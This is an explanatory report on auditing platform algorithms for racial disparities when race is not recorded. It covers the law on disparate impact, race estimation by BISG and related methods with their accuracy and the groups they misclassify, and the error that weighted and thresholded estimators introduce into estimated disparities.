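# Fairness audits of platform algorithms without individual race or ethnicity data

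## Why measure racial disparities, and why do platforms lack the data?

A fairness audit of an algorithm compares its results for different groups of people. Researchers, regulators and companies have audited four main kinds of system for racial disparities. A ranking system puts people or items in order, as LinkedIn's search tool does when it lists candidates for a recruiter. A recommendation system picks items for each user, such as posts in a feed or suggested vacancies. An ad delivery system selects who sees an advertisement from among the people the advertiser was willing to reach. In algorithmic lending, a model predicts how likely an applicant is to repay, and the lender uses that prediction to approve, refuse or price the loan. Most of the companies running these systems have no record of their users' race, so auditors have to find that information another way or work without it.

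An auditor measures outcome disparities, which are differences between groups in what a system gives them. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. The gap is 10 percentage points, and the ratio is 50/60, or 0.83. Both figures are useful because the same gap can go with very different ratios. Approval rates of 20% and 10% also leave a gap of 10 points, but the ratio is 0.5, meaning Black applicants are half as likely as white applicants to be approved. In ranking, the outcome might be the quality of the search results each group sees, and in advertising, each group's share of the views.

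### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A disparity does not by itself establish discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) explains the two theories of discrimination in US law. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when a loan officer turns people down because of their race. Disparate impact requires no intent and occurs when a neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The Supreme Court first applied the disparate-impact theory in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, where the company's job criteria excluded a disproportionate number of Black applicants and had no significant relation to job performance.

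A statistical gap is never enough by itself to win a disparate-impact case, which goes through up to three steps. In the Research Service's example, an employer requires stockroom workers to be six feet tall. Applicants must first show that this particular rule excludes far more women than men. (Employment regulators generally look for a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's, so a ratio of 0.83 would not qualify.) The employer can then reply that workers need to reach the shelves. The applicants may still win if they show that step stools would solve the problem.

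The justification step matters a great deal in lending, where courts accept creditworthiness as a reason for unequal results. As Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, a low approval ratio may reflect real differences in credit risk, so an auditor who finds one still needs to explain it. In April 2026, the US consumer finance regulator decided to stop using disparate impact under the main credit discrimination statute, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

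### Why deleting race is not enough

Keeping race out of a model rules out the plainest form of disparate treatment but does little about disparities, because other inputs carry much of the same information. Suppose a lender's model considers only where applicants live, and approves 70% of applicants from the north of a city and 40% of those from the south, regardless of race. If 80% of white applicants and only 30% of Black applicants live in the north, the lender will approve 64% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black approval rate to the white approval rate is 0.77.

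Real models have many more inputs than this. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), an employee of the lending platform Upstart, writes that ZIP codes, surnames and occupations can all carry the same information as race. Combinations of inputs can also reveal personal traits. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a person's browsing history, which can reveal a trait such as gender.

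To delete these inputs as well, a company would first have to find them, which is hard. Sharma describes a yes/no feature that is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for some of its members. If the "yes" is rare, the feature correlates only weakly with group membership overall, and a routine check may miss it. Yet every "yes" identifies a member of the group, and a flexible model can treat those people differently. There are also inputs that lenders will not give up. Credit scores clearly differ between racial groups, but practitioners have agreed to use them anyway.

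Two studies of real race-blind systems show how far the results can diverge. The US tax authority does not know taxpayers' race when it selects returns to examine. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, nonetheless found that it audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. (They give a range because they did not know anyone's race either.)

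Coots and colleagues found a disparity in the opposite direction in about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform whose model excludes race. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should be about equally profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, which suggests that Black borrowers paid less than their risk warranted. The researchers did not have the lender's risk score, so they built their own race-blind model from the same inputs, and it underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default. Adding race to the model corrected the error, but it would have been illegal and would have raised Black borrowers' average interest rate by 0.8 percentage points.

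Nobody can work out the size or even the direction of a disparity from a list of a model's inputs, so somebody has to measure it. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, justified its own plans to do so in *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products*, where its civil rights head, Austin (2021), wrote, "We can't address what we can't measure." A poll by an advocacy group, the US civil rights coalition The Leadership Conference, suggests that the public wants measurement too. It found that 75% of adults would require companies using AI for decisions on jobs, loans and housing to prove that it does not discriminate.

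### Why the data are missing

*What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 38 people at 26 organisations, nearly all of them working for technology companies. Almost every company that collected its own data had its users' age and gender, but outside employment, healthcare and some financial services, few practitioners had direct access to data on race, and most did not try to test for racial bias. "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'" said a product manager in social media.

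Many platforms never asked users for their race. People can join a social network without stating it, and a company that wants the data later has to ask millions of existing users, who may well wonder why. One interviewee imagined the public asking why they should trust a company already in trouble over data with this information. Company lawyers worried that a firm that finds a disparity and has no plan to fix it has produced evidence for anyone who wants to sue. Several interviewees thought it was often easier for a company not to collect the data and not to draw attention to the issue, so the lack of race data is partly a choice.

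Inconsistent laws also account for some of the missing data. US mortgage lenders must ask applicants about race, but lenders offering most other consumer credit are not allowed to. Rieke, Bogen and Ahmed (2020), in *Awareness in Practice*, found similar inconsistencies across employment, credit and healthcare. According to *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026), the credit restriction began as a protection against malicious decision-makers, and France declines to compile racial statistics as a matter of principle. European data protection law treats race as a special category with extra safeguards. Few of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed read that law as a complete ban, but their companies tended to avoid coming close to breaking it, even though most interviewees worked in the US.

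Companies that do ask users for demographic information get few answers (LinkedIn has them from about 6% of its US members), and the people who answer are unlikely to be typical. When one social media team asked its users about giving more of this information, a common reaction was "what are you not showing me?" Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* argues that members of disenfranchised groups have particular reason to hold back, given how often others have watched and profiled them. If they do, an audit will be least accurate for the groups it is supposed to protect.

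In surveys, people seem more willing than these response rates suggest. In the UK government's *Demographic Data Survey Full Report*, most respondents said they would be comfortable giving demographic data to a third party that checks systems for fairness. They were least positive about a scenario in which large technology companies handled data on their sexuality. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe, who likewise trusted research centres more than companies. These job seekers put privacy first when asked directly what mattered to them, but the audit's purpose and the payment offered weighed more when they chose between specific schemes. Who asks for the data appears to matter a good deal. The surveys probably overstate how many people would share their data, though, because agreeing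 to a hypothetical scheme commits them to nothing.

### Self-reported and perceived race

An auditor also has to decide what "race" means. Self-reported race is the race or ethnicity that people state for themselves, while perceived race is what others would attribute to them, for example from a name and photo. Bogen (2024) writes in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, that experts strongly recommend self-reports. Observers are often wrong. One healthcare study compared observers' labels with patients' own answers and found error rates of up to 66%.

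But whether a racial label is wrong depends on the question being studied. If a host on a rental site turns guests away after looking at their names and photos, the relevant measure is the race the host perceived, and a guest's self-report may be the less accurate guide to it. Self-reports are better suited to studying a credit model that doesn't use photos.

US audits usually take their racial and ethnic categories from the government. The traditional census scheme records race (White, Black or African American, American Indian or Alaska Native, Asian, or Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander) separately from ethnicity (Hispanic or Latino, or not). The Census Bureau has been moving towards more detailed options, but auditors often merge race and ethnicity into one list and drop the smaller groups. Bogen notes that Colorado's insurance regulator settled on four categories (Hispanic, Black,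 Asian/Pacific Islander and white), and that New York City lets auditors of hiring software leave out any category below 2% of the data. A rule like New York's can easily exclude Native Americans from an audit.

### Four substitutes for recorded race

The first substitute is a small sample of people who report their own race. LinkedIn runs a voluntary survey to collect this information, and YouTube has run one for its video creators. A few thousand answers from a random sample would be very useful, but these respondents are volunteers, and it is hard to correct for that. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that LinkedIn tried. The corrected figures were correct in direction, but the company could not rely on their size.

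An auditor can instead estimate race from proxies, meaning information that stands in for it. The standard US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and area to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. In Bogen's example, a person is estimated to be 73% likely to be white, 22% Black, 4% Asian or Pacific Islander and 1% Hispanic. The method is attractive because a company can use it for nearly everyone whose name and address it has.

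Bogen distinguishes this from a more cautious use of proxies, in which the auditor compares places and draws no conclusion about individuals. Researchers at Twitter, for instance, studied its timeline using the racial make-up of users' counties. This approach produces weaker findings, because a model that disfavours applicants from majority-Black ZIP codes may or may not disfavour Black applicants, many of whom live elsewhere.

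Another option is to have people look at names or photos and record the race they perceive, as an outside partner did for a subset of users of the rental site Airbnb. This is the natural way to measure perceived race, but it means paying people to guess strangers' race, and some practitioners interviewed by Andrus and colleagues expected a backlash.

Finally, an auditor can match users to an outside dataset that already records race. Researchers have used one such dataset, North Carolina's public voter file, to study Meta's ad delivery and to check estimates of taxpayers' race. The file covers only people who registered to vote. Matching by name also produces more errors for people with hyphenated surnames and in communities where many people share a few names.

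These methods work well together. Meta, for example, paid a panel of users to state their race and used the answers to check its BISG estimates.

### What "without collecting race data" can mean

Companies often say their audits work without collecting race data, but that description covers several quite different arrangements. It can mean that the company never asked people their race. This is true of a county-level study like Twitter's, which attaches no race to any user, and also of a company that runs BISG on every customer.

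It can also mean that the company estimates race briefly and then deletes the result. LinkedIn computes racial probabilities when it needs them, encrypts them immediately, and destroys them after adding up the totals. It never assigns a member to a single race or stores the estimates on disk. Still, racial probabilities for each member in the test exist during the calculation.

An outside organization may hold the data instead of the platform. In 2022 Instagram invited a random selection of its US users to take an optional survey on their race, run by the polling company YouGov. Instagram (2022) said YouGov would encrypt the answers, split them into parts, distribute the parts among outside research institutions and delete its own copy after 30 days. Instagram would receive only totals.

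A platform that says "we only see totals" is describing only the output of its audit. LinkedIn, which estimated users' race, and Instagram, which had a pollster ask for it, could both say this. Anyone judging the claim also needs to know what data went into the audit, who held it and for how long. Bogen warns that an inferred trait can still count as personal data under European and California privacy law, and a lawyer told Andrus and colleagues that it was an open question whether a company must hand over its guesses when users ask to see their data.

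## How is race estimated from names, places and photos?

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates race from surname and address together, because either one alone is a poor guide for most Americans. It works well enough that health insurers, regulators and platforms all use it.

The method comes from health research. Health plans wanted to know whether members of different racial groups received equal care, but often had no record of members' race. Fiscella and Fremont, in *Use of Geocoding and Surname Analysis to Estimate Race and Ethnicity*, applied surname and address one after the other and found the approach promising for estimating the racial make-up of a health plan. Elliott, Fremont and colleagues (2008), in *A New Method for Estimating Race/Ethnicity and Associated Disparities*, used Bayes' rule to combine surname and address into one probability. They tested it on 1,973,362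 members of a national health plan who had reported their own race. Elliott, Morrison and colleagues (2009), in *Using the Census Bureau's Surname List to Improve Estimates of Race/Ethnicity*, added the then-newest census surname list, which gave BISG its present form.

Other fields soon adopted the method. The US consumer finance regulator, CFPB (2014), used it for lending because it was more accurate than surname or area alone. A credit bureau applied it to borrowers' files for *Trends in medical debt in the United States*. It has also been used as evidence in federal voting rights cases, and an appeals court upheld that use, according to Greengard and Gelman (2023) in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation*.

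### Deriving the estimate

BISG needs two tables. The first gives P(r|s), the share of people with surname s who belong to racial group r. It comes from the Census Bureau's list of every surname that at least 100 people have. The 2010 list has about 160,000 names, according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*. For people with rarer surnames, BISG estimates race from their area alone, as Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai point out in *ℓBISG* (2026).

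The second table gives P(g|r), the share of all Americans in group r who live in area g, such as a ZIP code or a single census block. The method uses this share instead of the area's racial make-up because the surname table already reflects how large each group is nationally, and multiplying it by the area's racial make-up would count group size twice.

The auditor wants P(r|s,g), the probability that someone with surname s who lives in area g belongs to group r. By definition:

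P(r|s,g) = P(r,s,g) / P(s,g)

The numerator can be split into P(s) × P(r|s) × P(g|r,s). The last term is a problem, because the public census tables do not break down each area's residents by race and surname together. BISG gets around this by assuming that, among people of the same race, surname and area are unrelated. P(g|r,s) then equals P(g|r), which is in the second table. P(s) is the same for every group and cancels out, leaving:

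P(r|s,g) = P(r|s) × P(g|r) / (the sum of this product over all groups)

In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 35% are Black and 5% are Hispanic. One of the example's two towns, Northfield, is home to 40 of every million white Americans, 25 of every million Black Americans and 20 of every million Hispanic Americans. For the other town, Southfield, the figures are 10, 200 and 20.

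| Group | Northfield: product | Northfield: estimate | Southfield: product | Southfield: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 × 40 = 24 | 71% | 0.60 × 10 = 6 | 8% |
| Black | 0.35 × 25 = 8.75 | 26% | 0.35 × 200 = 70 | 91% |
| Hispanic | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 3% | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 1% |
| Total | 33.75 | 100% | 77 | 100% |

Two people with the same surname can get very different estimates if they live in different places, though the address matters less when the surname is distinctive. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives sample estimates for made-up LinkedIn members. Someone named Diaz is 81% likely to be Hispanic in one California ZIP code and 78% likely in one in New York. But an area where nearly everyone has the same ethnicity can outweigh almost any surname. In a Puerto Rican ZIP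 code, someone named Washington is about 90% likely to be Hispanic and only 8% likely to be Black.

### Adding first names

In 2018 Voicu extended the method to first names. The extension, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), multiplies in P(f|r), the share of group r with first name f:

P(r|s,f,g) = P(r|s) × P(f|r) × P(g|r) / (the sum of this product over all groups)

Suppose the person in Northfield has a first name shared by 2 in 1,000 white Americans, 6 in 1,000 Black Americans and 1 in 1,000 Hispanic Americans. The products become 48, 52.5 and 1. The probability of being Black rises from 26% to 52%, and the most likely group changes from white to Black.

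BIFSG also assumes that first names are unrelated to surname and area among people of the same race. It requires a table of first names by race, which usually comes from mortgage applications rather than the census. *Trends in Missing Race and Ethnicity Information After Imputation*, which applied a variant of BIFSG to people buying health insurance through HealthCare.gov, warns that mortgage application data may misrepresent some groups because of long-standing inequalities in housing.

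### How accurate are the estimates?

The accuracy figures that studies quote for BISG are often high. *Trends in medical debt in the United States* cites concordance statistics of 0.95 for Hispanic people, 0.94 for Asian and Pacific Islander people, and 0.93 for both white and Black people. A concordance of 0.93 for Black people means that if you pick one Black person and one other person at random, the Black person will have the higher estimated probability of being Black 93% of the time. (Guessing would score 0.5.)

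But a method can rank people well and still put many of them in the wrong group. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, ran BIFSG on 1.85 million North Carolina voters, assigned each to their most probable group, and compared the result with the race on their voter registration. About 81% of the labels were right. The counts work out as follows for each group:

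| Self-reported group | Voters | Labelled correctly | Labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 91% |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 32% |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 13% |
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 21% |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 41% |

Xin and colleagues report 73.9% accuracy for Black voters. This is the share of people labelled Black who are Black, so it leaves out the 140,000 Black voters whom the method labelled white. An auditor should check whether a study reports this share or the share of Black voters who were labelled correctly.

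Results also vary by place. Argyle and Barber tested BISG on Florida voters and found an overall error rate of 15.1%, according to *STRATA* (2025). *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) compared BISG with machine-learning methods in several states. Machine learning classified individuals better, but every method's performance differed between states. The study advises researchers to collect some self-reports in each new setting to check their estimates.

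BISG is more accurate when researchers use its probabilities directly instead of converting them into labels. Chasalow and colleagues used it to estimate the racial make-up of Florida's voters. Assigning everyone to their most likely group overstated the white share by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the white share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates* notes that BISG was never designed to assign a race to individuals. Even with averaging, an estimated disparity can be badly wrong if the errors are related to the outcome.

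### Whom does BISG get wrong?

Black Americans are hard to identify because many have surnames that are also common among white Americans. For a surname like the invented one above, the most likely group will be white unless the address strongly suggests otherwise. BISG therefore tends to miss Black people who live in mostly white areas. *STRATA* reports Argyle and Barber's related finding that BISG often classifies members of racial minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as white. As a result, the Black applicants whom BISG identifies in a lending audit may well be poorer than those it misses.

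The results are worst for Native American and multiracial people. These groups are small, so even a surname that is unusually common among Native Americans may belong mostly to people of other races. In Argyle and Barber's Florida test, BISG missed 99% of the people in the "Other" category. The HealthCare.gov study found high accuracy overall but not for these two groups. The workers' compensation study in Washington state did not report results for them.

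BISG can also go wrong when someone takes a spouse's surname. It will assign a high probability of being Hispanic to a white woman who becomes Mrs Diaz, and a lower one than before to a Hispanic woman who becomes Mrs Miller. First names may help, since people usually keep them.

The address helps little in racially mixed areas. If a town were home to 30 of every million Americans in each racial or ethnic group, the estimate would match the national figures for the surname. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) describes BISG as making use of residential segregation, so it should work less well in less segregated areas.

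Badrinarayanan and colleagues cite evidence that BISG also performs worse for younger people, possibly because the census tables it uses date from 2010. These tables describe the whole US population, which may be quite different from a platform's users. McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing the national racial shares with those of the population under study when the auditor knows them, but most platforms don't know the racial shares of their users.

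### Why the independence assumption fails

BISG assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race, which is not quite true. Greengard and Gelman point out that people often live near relatives who share their surnames. Broad racial categories also combine groups that have different surnames and live in different places. For example, Korean surnames are common in Fort Lee, New Jersey, while Asian people across the river in Manhattan are much more likely to have Chinese surnames.

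The surname Lee shows how this can distort an estimate. Asian, white and Black Americans all use it, and Chasalow and colleagues note that most Lees on Florida's voter roll are white or Black. If Asian residents of Fort Lee are especially likely to be Korean, they are probably also more likely than other Asian Americans to be named Lee. BISG accounts for the town's many Asian residents but not for which surnames they have, so it would underestimate the chance that a Lee living there is Asian.

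Greengard and Gelman tested how much the assumption matters by building BISG's tables from Florida's voter file and then applying the method to the same voters. The tables were exactly right for these people, so any error had to come from the assumption. The statewide totals were close, with 2.1% too few Black voters and 1.9% too many Hispanic voters. The county figures were much worse. BISG undercounted Hispanic voters in 88% of counties, and by at least a quarter in nearly half of all counties. It undercounted Asian and Pacific Islander voters in 90% of counties. Overcounts in the remaining counties offset these errors in the state totals.

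Greengard and Gelman correct the estimates by adjusting them to match known totals, a procedure called raking. They take the number of people with each surname in each county from voter rolls, and each racial group's share of the state's voters from a census survey. In a separate test using census data, raking cut the average error in Florida's county estimates from 10% to 4%.

Other researchers are less worried about the assumption. McCartan and colleagues cite several studies in which BISG's probabilities were generally well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the people given a 70% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. Chasalow and colleagues measured how much names vary between counties within each racial group in Florida and North Carolina. Differences between counties explained at most 0.61% of the variation beyond what chance would produce. These results are compatible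 with Greengard and Gelman's, because a few mistakes in a county with few Hispanic voters can produce a large percentage error there but barely affect a statewide average. The assumption is probably less of a problem for a national platform auditing all its users than for a lender with customers in a few counties.

### LinkedIn's test on its own members

LinkedIn tested three versions of the method against the answers of members who had reported their own race: standard BISG, BIFSG, and a version that used first name and surname without location. It scored them by cross-entropy, which penalises a method more for giving a lower probability to a member's actual answer.

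Adding first names to BISG made no meaningful difference. Dropping location slightly improved the overall score but made the estimates worse for smaller groups. LinkedIn decided to use standard BISG. Osoba and colleagues describe it as the best performer overall, but its advantage over the version without location is that it does better for small groups, which is a good reason to prefer it in a fairness audit.

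The few members who answered LinkedIn's survey were volunteers, so the three methods might rank differently among other members. The first-name table came from an outside dataset, and a better table might have shown more benefit from using first names. The comparison also doesn't show whether the best of the three methods is accurate. Osoba and colleagues leave calibrating BISG for LinkedIn's members to future work.

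### Outside the United States

BISG depends on US census tables, so a platform can't use it in another country without similar tables there. Chasalow and colleagues say that tables of names by race rarely exist outside the US, and even the US tables cover only a few broad groups.

ℓBISG, an alternative to BISG, starts from lists of names typical of each group, which a large language model can write. Software scores every name by its resemblance to the names on each list and sorts similar names into clusters. The method then compares where each group lives with where each cluster is common to estimate how often members of each group have names in that cluster. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each group, given their name's cluster and where they live. On US voter files, ℓBISG was about as accurate as BISG, and it also estimated religious sect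 well from Lebanon's voter registry.

ℓBISG still normally needs to know where each group lives, which is a problem in a country like France that does not compile racial statistics. It can work without this information if nobody in one group has a name on another group's list. That may be realistic for groups with very distinct naming traditions, but it would be hard to achieve for Black and white Americans.

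### Judging race from a name and photo

Observers can judge race from a first name and photo, as they did for Airbnb, without using census tables. If several people judge each profile separately, the auditor can see how often they disagree. Their answers measure perceived race, whereas BISG estimates self-reported race.

Perceived race is the better target when the suspected discrimination comes from other users. Suppose hosts on a rental site accept 90% of the guests they take to be white and 80% of those they take to be Black. If hosts take one in five Black guests to be white, they will accept 82% of all guests who describe themselves as Black. An audit using perfect self-reports would find a gap of 8 percentage points, even though the hosts' reaction to perceived race produces a gap of 10. BISG could miss even more of the gap, because it relies on surnames and home addresses that hosts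 may never see.

Observers are useful only if they perceive race roughly as the hosts do. People from another country may categorize race differently, and some profiles have no photo or show a whole family. When observers disagree with the hosts, their labels obscure the gap, as self-reports do.

Choosing whether to estimate self-reported or perceived race is harder when an algorithm learns from users' behaviour. A model can rank freelancers without using their photos, but the clients whose past choices it was trained on probably saw them. If those clients avoided people they perceived as Black, the model may have learned to rank the same people lower, and an audit based on self-reported race would understate the effect.

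## How wrong can an estimated disparity be, and can the error be bounded?

An estimated disparity can be badly wrong even if every racial probability behind it is correct. The auditor must combine each person's BISG probabilities with outcomes such as loan approvals, and the two usual ways of doing so can give very different answers from the same data.

### Thresholding and weighting

Let p be the estimated probability that an applicant is Black, and let Y be 1 if the lender approved that applicant and 0 if it refused. The thresholded estimator labels everyone whose probability is above a cut-off as Black, and then treats the labels as if they were recorded race:

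Thresholded Black approval rate = (approved people with p above the cut-off) / (all people with p above the cut-off)

The auditor calculates a white approval rate in the same way and subtracts one rate from the other. The cut-off is normally at least 50% (the figure Meta uses for its housing ads), so nobody can get two labels. Some people get no label and are left out of the audit.

The weighted estimator keeps everyone. It counts a person who is 70% likely to be Black and 30% likely to be white as 0.7 of a Black applicant and 0.3 of a white one:

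Weighted Black approval rate = (sum of p × Y over all applicants) / (sum of p over all applicants)

Suppose a lender's applicants are all either Black or white, and the auditor's only proxy for race is whether they live in Eastside or Westside. Each area has 100 applicants, of whom 80% are Black in Eastside and 20% in Westside. The lender approves 40% of applicants in Eastside and 60% in Westside, regardless of race. It approves 32 of the 80 Black applicants in Eastside and 12 of the 20 in Westside, or 44 out of 100. It approves 8 of the 20 white applicants in Eastside and 48 of the 80 in Westside, or 56 out of 100, so the true gap is 12 percentage points.

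The weighted estimator gives exactly the right answer here. Eastside's 40 approvals count as 32 for Black applicants and Westside's 60 count as 12, again making 44 out of 100. The thresholded estimator with a 50% cut-off labels everyone in Eastside Black and everyone in Westside white, so it compares the two areas and gives a gap of 20 points.

But weighting can also fail completely. Suppose all the applicants live in one area that is half Black and half white, and the lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white ones. Everyone has a 50% probability of being Black, so the weighted estimator gives both groups the same approval rate, 50%. The estimated gap is zero when the true gap is 20 points. (The thresholded estimator gives no answer at all, because nobody's probability is above 50%.)

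### What weighting misses

In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) worked out exactly when the weighted estimator is wrong. Among applicants with the same proxy values, such as surname and ZIP code, let p be the share who are Black and y the share whom the lender approves. The weighted estimator attributes a fraction p of the approvals to Black applicants, so it assumes that a share p × y of the group is both Black and approved. The true share may be higher or lower, and the true share minus p × y is the covariance between being Black and being approved within this group.

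To get the error for the whole population, average this covariance over all applicants, divide by the Black share of applicants and reverse the sign:

Weighted Black approval rate − true Black approval rate = −E[Cov(B, Y | Z)] / P(B)

B is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for everyone else, Z stands for the proxies, and E means the average. The formula describes what happens with unlimited data and correct probabilities, so a bigger dataset doesn't remove the error. Mistakes in the BISG probabilities are an additional source of error.

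With only two groups, the covariance has a simple form. Let d be the white approval rate minus the Black approval rate among people with the same proxy values. The part of the gap that weighting misses is then:

True gap − weighted gap = E[p(1 − p) × d] / (P(B) × P(W))

P(B) and P(W) are the Black and white shares of all applicants. In the single mixed area, p(1 − p) is 0.25 and d is 20 points, so the formula gives 0.25 × 20 / 0.25 = 20, and weighting misses all 20 points. For the lender in Eastside and Westside, d is zero, so weighting misses nothing. If the proxies identify race almost perfectly, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so d has little effect on the error.

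An auditor without race data can't observe d. The table compares the original lender with a second lender that approves white applicants 20 percentage points more often than Black applicants in each area.

| | Eastside (80% Black) | Westside (20% Black) | Both areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lender: Black applicants | 40% | 60% | 44% |
| Original lender: white applicants | 40% | 60% | 56% |
| Second lender: Black applicants | 36% | 44% | 38% |
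| Second lender: white applicants | 56% | 64% | 62% |
| Either lender: all applicants | 40% | 60% | 50% |

The second lender's true gap is about 25 points, more than twice the original lender's. But the auditor has only the bottom row and each area's racial make-up, which are the same for both lenders, so weighting estimates a gap of 12 points for each.

Weighting probably understates most gaps of this kind. McCartan and colleagues prove that it always does if a lender is more likely to approve white applicants than Black applicants with the same surname, address and other observed characteristics. In US mortgage records that include race, Chen and colleagues found that most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and that weighting understated both the white-Black and white-Hispanic approval gaps.

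An estimate can also overstate the disparity. Chen and colleagues describe a hypothetical lender that favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood. In a high-income neighbourhood it approves 80% of the disadvantaged group and 70% of the advantaged group, and in a low-income one it approves 30% and 20%. The advantaged group makes up 70% of the high-income neighbourhood and 30% of the low-income one, so its overall approval rate is still 10 points higher. Weighting would put the gap at about 18 points, and thresholding would put it at 46.

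Weighting has no such error when the proxies capture everything that links race to the outcome. McCartan and colleagues point out that an algorithm could meet this condition if the auditor built all of the algorithm's inputs into the racial probabilities. People with identical inputs get identical decisions, so d would be zero. A platform auditing its own model knows the inputs, but it would also need to know how they are distributed within each racial group, and the census has no tables for browsing history or past clicks. Standard BISG uses only surname and area, while a lender's model may use income, debts and much else.

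### Why thresholding is harder to predict

Thresholding makes two kinds of mistake. It gives some people a label that doesn't belong to them, and it leaves some members of the group out. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the resulting error, which simplifies to:

Error in a group's thresholded approval rate = (share of labelled people who are not in the group) × (their approval rate − the rate for correctly labelled members) − (share of the group left out) × (their approval rate − the rate for correctly labelled members)

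For the original lender, the error comes only from the people thresholding leaves out. It leaves out the 20% of Black applicants who live in Westside, where the approval rate is 20 points higher than in Eastside, so its estimate of the Black approval rate is 4 points too low. It also leaves out the white applicants who live in Eastside, so its estimate of the white rate is 4 points too high. Together these errors make the estimated gap 20 points when the true gap is 12.

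For the second lender, the errors push the estimated Black approval rate in opposite directions. The white Eastside applicants labelled Black have an approval rate of 56%, compared with 36% for their Black neighbours, so including them raises the estimate. Leaving out Westside's Black applicants lowers it by less. The thresholded gap is again 20 points, but the true gap is about 25, so thresholding understates the disparity.

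Chen and colleagues think overstatement is more likely in US lending, because people in mostly white areas tend to have higher incomes and get more loans approved. In their mortgage data, thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and a higher cut-off increased the overstatement. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%, and those who still had a label came from the most segregated areas.

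The 50% cut-off did better partly because its errors happened to offset each other. There is no reason to expect the same balance at another company, so this result is weak grounds for using a low cut-off elsewhere. Without recorded race, an auditor also cannot find the best cut-off. Weighting is the better default because it has only one source of error, and an auditor who knows the industry may be able to guess the direction of that error. Its estimate should still be treated as approximate.

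### Using estimated race in a regression

Many audits use regression, which estimates the gap between groups while holding other factors constant. A regression that uses BISG labels in place of recorded race has the same problems that thresholding causes elsewhere. Xin and colleagues tested this on the 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose estimated labels they had compared with self-reported race.

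The outcome in their study was the price of car insurance. They took average monthly premiums by ZIP code, age and gender from a comparison website, for the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters, and assigned each voter the matching premium. All the premiums were for an imaginary driver with a clean record and good credit, who drove a 2017 Honda Accord and bought the minimum cover. Racial gaps could therefore arise only because groups differed in where they lived, their age or their gender.

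Mislabelling mixes the groups together. Of the people labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. If each group has its own average premium, the average for people labelled Black will be a blend of these averages, in proportion to who actually has the label:

Average for label j = (sum over groups k of the number of people from k labelled j × the true average for k) / (number of people labelled j)

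By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. According to the formula and the study's counts, premiums for people labelled Black should average $2.08 above the true white average. Premiums for people labelled white should average $0.37 above it, mainly because 11% of the people given that label are Black. This mixing of groups would by itself reduce the estimated gap to $1.71.

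The table gives each group's premium gap with white voters in dollars a month. For "mixing alone", the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for their self-reported group before comparing the labels.

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

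Labelling errors unrelated to price would shrink every gap by mixing the groups. With the actual premiums, however, the estimated Black–white gap was 29% too large because the errors were related to price. The method is more likely to label people Black in heavily Black ZIP codes, where premiums are higher, and it labels many Black voters in whiter, cheaper ZIP codes as white.

Statistical controls didn't remove the error in the Black–white gap. With adjustment for age and gender, the gap was $2.55 using self-reported race and $3.26 using estimated race. Adding each ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment reduced these figures to $1.74 and $2.27, so the estimate was still about 30% too high. With controls, the Asian and Hispanic estimates were close to the figures based on self-reported race. An auditor looking only at those two groups could have concluded that the estimated labels worked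 well.

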